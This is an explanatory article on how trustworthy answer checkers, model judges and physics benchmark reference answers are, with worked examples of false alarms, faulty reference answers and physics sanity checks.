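Of the planted errors, 85% changed the result by at least 5%, so these detection rates may not hold for subtler mistakes. In a follow-up test, Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 6 of 20 results that lacked the distance correction, even though it had applied the correction in all 20 of its own calculations. Some errors are too small for any comparison of final answers to detect. In the hardest beam-calibration problems, two of the omitted corrections never changed the answer enough for the grader to reject it.

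Researchers can also plant a wrong premise. *LLM-Assisted Generation of Transparent, Open-Source Multiphysics Models of Electrochemical Devices* (2026) describes putting false physics into the written specification that an AI agent had to turn into code. The agent got credit for catching the error only if it logged the error as a defect, along with the affected equation and a proposed correction. The researchers also edited any explanatory text that mentioned the affected quantity, so the agent couldn't find the error just by noticing a contradiction in the document. The same design could test whether a checker notices a wrong law or boundary condition.

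Planted errors may not resemble the ones that models make on their own. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) tested AI reviewers on 100 errors planted in research papers and acknowledges this limit. It also spread the errors evenly across categories, though some kinds are probably more common than others, and it did not measure false alarms.

The labels can be wrong too, because a change meant to spoil an answer may leave it correct. *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026) had two people review 200 cases without seeing the labels, and their review showed that about four labels were wrong. Measured against the corrected labels, the checker accepted two of 100 invalid cases and rejected two of 100 valid ones, so its errors were about as common as wrong labels.

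A program can generate unusual forms of a correct answer and label them at the same time. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) rewrites a reference answer in ways that cannot change its meaning, so any rejection is a false alarm. It also makes changes that alter the meaning, so any acceptance is a miss. Because nobody has to grade the cases by hand, it was practical to collect 307,420 verdicts from four checkers.

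*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of checkers used to train language models. In one audit, four configurations of common mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same set of equivalent rewrites. One checker in the audit also accepted answers that were off by one whenever the reference answer was 10,000 or more. A relative tolerance of one part in 10,000 would have this effect, which would be a serious fault in a problem that asks for an exact number of quantum states.

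Rule-based checkers mostly err by rejecting correct answers. In one surveyed study, they accepted 86% to 93% of correct answers in mathematics but only 35% to 58% in general science. Model judges tend to accept too many wrong answers. On 500 mathematics problems, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a model judge rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones.

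### Why most alarms can be false

Even a checker with low error rates can raise mostly false alarms if wrong answers are rare. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 40 are physically impossible and 960 are correct. A physics check catches 90% of the impossible answers and wrongly flags 5% of the correct ones. It therefore flags 36 impossible answers and 48 correct ones, so 57% of its flags are false alarms.

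| Answers | Flagged | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible | 36 | 4 | 40 |
| Correct | 48 | 912 | 960 |
| Total | 84 | 916 | 1,000 |

Only 36 of the 84 flags, or 43%, are right, but 912 of the 916 accepted answers are correct. A user who discarded every flagged answer would remove 36 impossible answers and lose 48 correct ones.

The result depends heavily on the *base rate*, the share of answers that are impossible. If 500 of the 1,000 answers were impossible, as in a test set split evenly between possible and impossible answers, the same check would raise 450 true alarms and 25 false ones, and 95% of its alarms would be right. If only 10 were impossible, it would raise 9 true alarms and about 50 false ones, and only 15% of its alarms would be right. The alarms therefore become less trustworthy as models improve, even if the check stays the same.

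Nusrat worked this out for a clinic where 1% of calculations are wrong. Claude Opus 5.5, when shown only the results, would be right in about 20% of its alarms. For the seven weaker checkers, the share would be at most 9%. GPT-6.1-Sol raised no false alarms, so its estimate is 100%, but it was tested on only 150 correct results. A checker that raises false alarms on 2% of correct results would have about a 5% chance of raising none in 150. If GPT-6.1-Sol's false-alarm rate were 2%, only about a third of its alarms would be right. A test set therefore needs many correct answers if wrong ones will be rare in practice.

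A second check on the flagged answers can remove most of the false alarms. If it has the same error rates as the first check and its mistakes are independent, it confirms about 32 of the 36 true alarms and two of the 48 false ones. Of the confirmed flags, 93% are right, but the number of missed errors rises from four to about eight. If both checks apply the same rule outside its scope, they will flag the same correct answers, so their agreement won't be evidence that those answers are wrong.

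### A model that inspects physical constraints

*LLM-driven design of physics-constrained constitutive models* measured how reliable a language model's objections are. A model called the Creator writes code that predicts how rubber, brain tissue or skin responds to stretching. A second model, the Inspector, reads the code and judges whether it satisfies nine physical constraints. For example, the stored energy must be zero when the material is undeformed, and rotating the whole sample must not change it. If the Inspector objects, the Creator has to revise the code.

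Separate numerical programs supplied the ground truth by testing the finished code on many deformations. The table shows how often accepted code passed all of these tests, with each percentage based on 120 pieces of code.

| Setup | Claude Opus 4.7 | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Creator alone | 90% | 47% |
| Creator and Inspector | 95% | 60% |
| Inspector with numerical tools | 93% | 83% |

The researchers conclude that the Inspector makes the results more trustworthy. For Opus, however, the gain is only six pieces of code out of 120, which could be chance. In a random sample of the code that the Opus Inspector rejected, 97% satisfied every constraint and only one piece broke one. Since 90% of the code was compliant without any inspection, a rejection by Opus did not indicate a real fault. Kimi's rejections were more often correct, as 63% of the code it rejected broke a constraint.

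In the third setup, the Inspector could run the numerical tests itself when it was unsure. Kimi usually ran either all of them or none, and compliance rose to 83%. Opus typically ran one or two. Its unfounded objections became much rarer, but compliance did not improve, because in a few cases it wrongly judged a constraint satisfied without testing it. The tests were the same programs that supplied the ground truth, so a system that always ran all of them and accepted only code that passed would score 100% by this measure. The researchers left the choice to the Inspector to measure the models' own judgment.

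After an objection, the Inspector approved the Creator's next version 90% of the time with Opus and 72% with Kimi. These figures measure how often the Inspector considered the fault fixed, and it could approve a version without running a numerical test. Many of Opus's objections were unfounded, so there was often nothing to fix.

The numerical tests can miss violations. One deformation with negative stored energy proves that the code breaks the rule against negative energy, but positive energy at all of the roughly 35 deformations in the basic test set does not prove that the code obeys it, because an untested deformation might still have negative energy. Another test stretches a simulated sample, returns it to its original shape and checks that no energy has appeared. Stretching skin only within its plane would not reveal a false force that appears when the skin shears out of the plane,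 so the researchers added a cycle with out-of-plane shear.

Failing a test proves that an answer is physically impossible only if the test matches the physical law. The study's stability test is deliberately stricter than necessary for materials whose volume cannot change, because it also includes small changes in volume. Code that failed only on those changes could still describe a real material.

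False alarms made the code less compliant when the researchers shortened the prompts to name the constraints without explaining them. On one rubber dataset, 83% of the code from the Opus Creator alone was compliant, but with the Inspector, none of the 30 accepted pieces was. The Inspector kept reporting violations of constraints that the code already satisfied, and the Creator responded by adding a term that depends on the determinant of the deformation matrix, which gives the change in volume. All 30 pieces then failed the material symmetry test. With the numerical tools, 90% of the code was compliant.

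Even this result depends on the definition of ground truth. Rotations leave the determinant unchanged, while reflections reverse its sign. If the added term depends only on the determinant, the code must have failed on the mirror-image deformations in the test, where the determinant is −1. Real rubber cannot reach such a state, so the symmetry test arguably went outside its scope.

### When the reference answer is wrong

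Most physics benchmarks use answers worked out by people as ground truth. Ansari and colleagues examined how reliable those answers are in six benchmarks. Physics faculty and graduate researchers reviewed problems in their own fields and assigned each apparent failure to one of three causes. A benchmark error means the question or its reference answer is faulty. A grader error means both are sound but the grading program rejects a correct answer. A model error means the model's answer is wrong.

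| Benchmark | Cases | Model errors | Grader errors | Benchmark errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | 56 | 3 | 40 | 13 |
| PRISM-Physics | 74 | 0 | 48 | 26 |
| UGPhysics | 22 | 1 | 3 | 18 |
| HLE-Physics | 98 | 8 | 4 | 86 |
| CMT-Benchmark | 32 | 2 | unknown | 30 |
| CritPt | 26 | 5 | unknown | 21 |
| All six | 308 | 19 | 95 | 194 |

Benchmark errors account for 63% of the cases, grader errors for 31% and model errors for 6%. This is partly because even a modest number of faulty questions will outnumber the mistakes of a model that gets nearly everything right.

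One of the grader errors was on a problem about three identical balls on a smooth table, with a rope around them and a fourth ball resting on top. The task is to find the tension in the rope if each ball weighs P. The model answered P/(3√6), and the reference answer is √6P/18. Multiplying the top and bottom of the model's answer by √6 gives the reference answer, and both are about 0.136P. PHYBench's grader, which compares the structure of two formulas, gave the model's answer a score of zero.

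Evaluating both formulas at P = 1 would have shown that they agree. A physics check could have confirmed the answer without a reference answer. The top ball pushes each lower ball outward with a force of P/(3√2), or 0.236P, and the rope pulls it inward with √3 times the tension, which is also 0.236P.

Some of the faulty reference answers would have failed a physics check. One HLE-Physics question asks for the ratio of two quantities of the form 1 − cos θ, where θ is the angle between two stars. Neither quantity can be negative, so their ratio can't be either, yet the reference answer is −√2. The person who wrote it made an arithmetic error, and the model's answer of 2 − √2, about 0.59, was right.

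In a PHYBench question, two spacecraft travel at equal speeds relative to a flowing medium, and an outside observer measures their speeds as v₁ and v₂. The task is to find the slowest possible flow. The reference formula simplifies to zero, which can't be right when v₁ and v₂ differ, because the observer would measure equal speeds if the medium were at rest. Running such checks on reference answers before publishing a benchmark would take little effort.

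Readers can catch other faults only by noticing that something is missing. A PRISM-Physics question asks for an electron's flight time without giving a distance or any timing data. The reference answer is 33 nanoseconds, which is physically possible. The model replied that the question didn't give enough information.

### What the corrected scores show

Ansari and colleagues removed or repaired the faulty questions and graded new answers with a model judge. The table shows the average score over four attempts, before and after the corrections. The earlier CritPt scores come from the testing firm Artificial Analysis and are averages over five attempts.

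| Benchmark | Questions | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6-Sol | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | 100 → 87 | 39.5% → 87.6% | 26.5% → 90.2% | 46.5% → 89.9% |
| PRISM-Physics | 100 → 74 | 7.5% → 84.8% | 13.0% → 94.6% | 11.3% → 87.8% |
| UGPhysics | 100 → 82 | 78.3% → 87.8% | 83.0% → 92.1% | 86.5% → 90.9% |
| HLE-Physics | 202 → 116 | 47.0% → 75.7% | 47.3% → 78.7% | 41.0% → 64.9% |
| CMT-Benchmark | 50 → 49 | 53.5% → 85.2% | 61.0% → 87.2% | 50.5% → 78.1% |
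| CritPt | 70 → 54 | 28.6% → 78.2% | 32.3% → 87.5% | 17.7% → 54.6% |

The corrections changed rankings as well as scores. On PHYBench, GPT-5.6-Sol went from last of the three models to first.

The team's choice of cases limits the conclusions that these numbers support. For the first four benchmarks in the table, reviewers saw only questions on which the grader had rejected every attempt by GPT-5.6-Sol. They could find false alarms but not misses, because nobody reviewed the answers that the grader had accepted. If a model's answer matched a faulty reference answer, the question stayed in the benchmark and the model kept its point. For CritPt and CMT-Benchmark, experts reviewed every question in the audited set, but the grader errors are unknown because the experts had no individual grading decisions to compare with.

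Removing questions that the model failed also raises its score automatically. On HLE-Physics, GPT-5.6-Sol's original score of 47.3% corresponds to about 95 of 202 questions. If all of that credit came from the 116 remaining questions, its score on them would already have been about 82%, so the removals alone could explain the rise to 78.7%. The two scores cover different sets of questions, but this doesn't make the corrected score wrong, because a faulty question can't properly test a model.

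The comparison is cleaner for CMT-Benchmark because the team kept 49 of its 50 questions and used the same grading method throughout, but it still depends on the experts' judgment because they repaired 29 of those questions. The official reference answers for CritPt are not public, so the reviewers derived their own.

The reviewers often disagreed. On the first four benchmarks, two people reviewed 196 of the 250 rejected questions and chose different causes for 56 of the 196 (29%). A third reviewer settled each disagreement. In 22 cases one reviewer blamed the model and the other did not, which is more than the 12 model errors in the final count for those benchmarks. The share of model errors is probably small, but the exact share depends on how the third reviewer decided.

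### Mistakes in the experts' own solutions

A similar thing happened with *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026), a new benchmark of 50 unpublished problems that theoretical physicists had recently written. A typical problem would take a leading expert about a day or less. To avoid grading errors like the one with the rope, *TheoPhysEval* gives values for the symbols and asks for numbers wherever possible.

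*I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Kagan-Kans, 2026) describes how the errors were found. GPT-6-Astra at first seemed to have solved nearly 90% of the problems. The researchers showed it the human solutions to the rest and asked where it had gone wrong. Its response was that the mistakes were in the human solutions. After the experts checked these, found subtle errors and corrected them, Astra's final score was 49 out of 50.

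A rise from nearly 90% to 98% suggests that about one in ten of the experts' solutions contained an error. Andreas Karch, a physicist at the University of Texas at Austin who wrote one of the solutions, now has Astra check one of his old papers a day. Nearly every check produces at least one comment.

Chandra and colleagues describe corrections only where Astra had disagreed with the experts. As in the Yale audit, an error shared by the model and the reference answer could have gone unnoticed. After the final runs, the researchers found two questions that didn't fully specify their conventions, so they adjusted the grading to allow the models' choices. They ran each system only once, so a difference of a problem or two between systems could be due to chance.

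Astra also raised false alarms. In a separate run without web access, it solved 46 problems and failed four, two of which it wrongly declared impossible to solve.

### Would a physics check catch the remaining errors?

Ansari and colleagues also looked at 45 questions from the corrected benchmarks on which GPT-5.6-Sol still gave fewer than two accepted answers in four attempts. They describe three recurring patterns and give two examples of each.

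In some cases the model answered a related question instead of the one asked. One problem asks for the sum of three symmetry factors, which are whole numbers that count the symmetries of a diagram. The model correctly found 48, 16 and 128, which add up to 192, but it reported 1/48 + 1/16 + 1/128, or about 0.09. A units check would accept this because both results are pure numbers. A rule that a sum of symmetry factors must be a whole number would catch the error, but someone would have to write that rule for this question. In the other example, about light passing through two slits, the model used a wavelength that the question excluded. Its answer was plausible for that wavelength, so no physics check would catch the error without referring back to the question.

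The model also overlooked cases that the questions allowed. It accepted a claim that a system of electrons is superconducting, although the question allowed the electrons' hopping strength to be zero. Electrons that can't hop between sites can't carry a current, so a limiting-case check at zero would have caught the error. In another problem, the model left out the complex phases of some parameters, and one attempt explicitly assumed that the parameters were real. A check that tried only real values would miss this error, so the checker would have to take each parameter's allowed range from the question and test complex values too.

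The third pattern is using a valid result outside its scope. In a problem about a projectile that explodes in flight, the model used the motion of the center of mass to infer where the fragments land. But the fragments may land at different times, and once one lands, the ground exerts a force on it.

Suppose a projectile is 20 m up and moving horizontally at 10 m/s when it splits into two equal pieces, one thrown upward at 15 m/s and the other downward at 15 m/s. With g = 10 m/s², the upward piece lands after 4 s, 40 m away, and the downward piece lands after 1 s, 10 m away, so their average distance is 25 m. The center-of-mass argument gives an average of 20 m, because the unbroken projectile would have landed there after 2 s. Calculating each piece's path separately exposes the mistake. A physics check that stored the center-of-mass rule without the conditions under which it holds would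 accept 20 m and reject the correct answer of 25 m.

In the other example of this pattern, three of the four attempts copied a minus sign from a paper about a related calculation. Units don't depend on sign, so a units check would miss the error. A physics check could catch it only if some law fixed the sign of the result.
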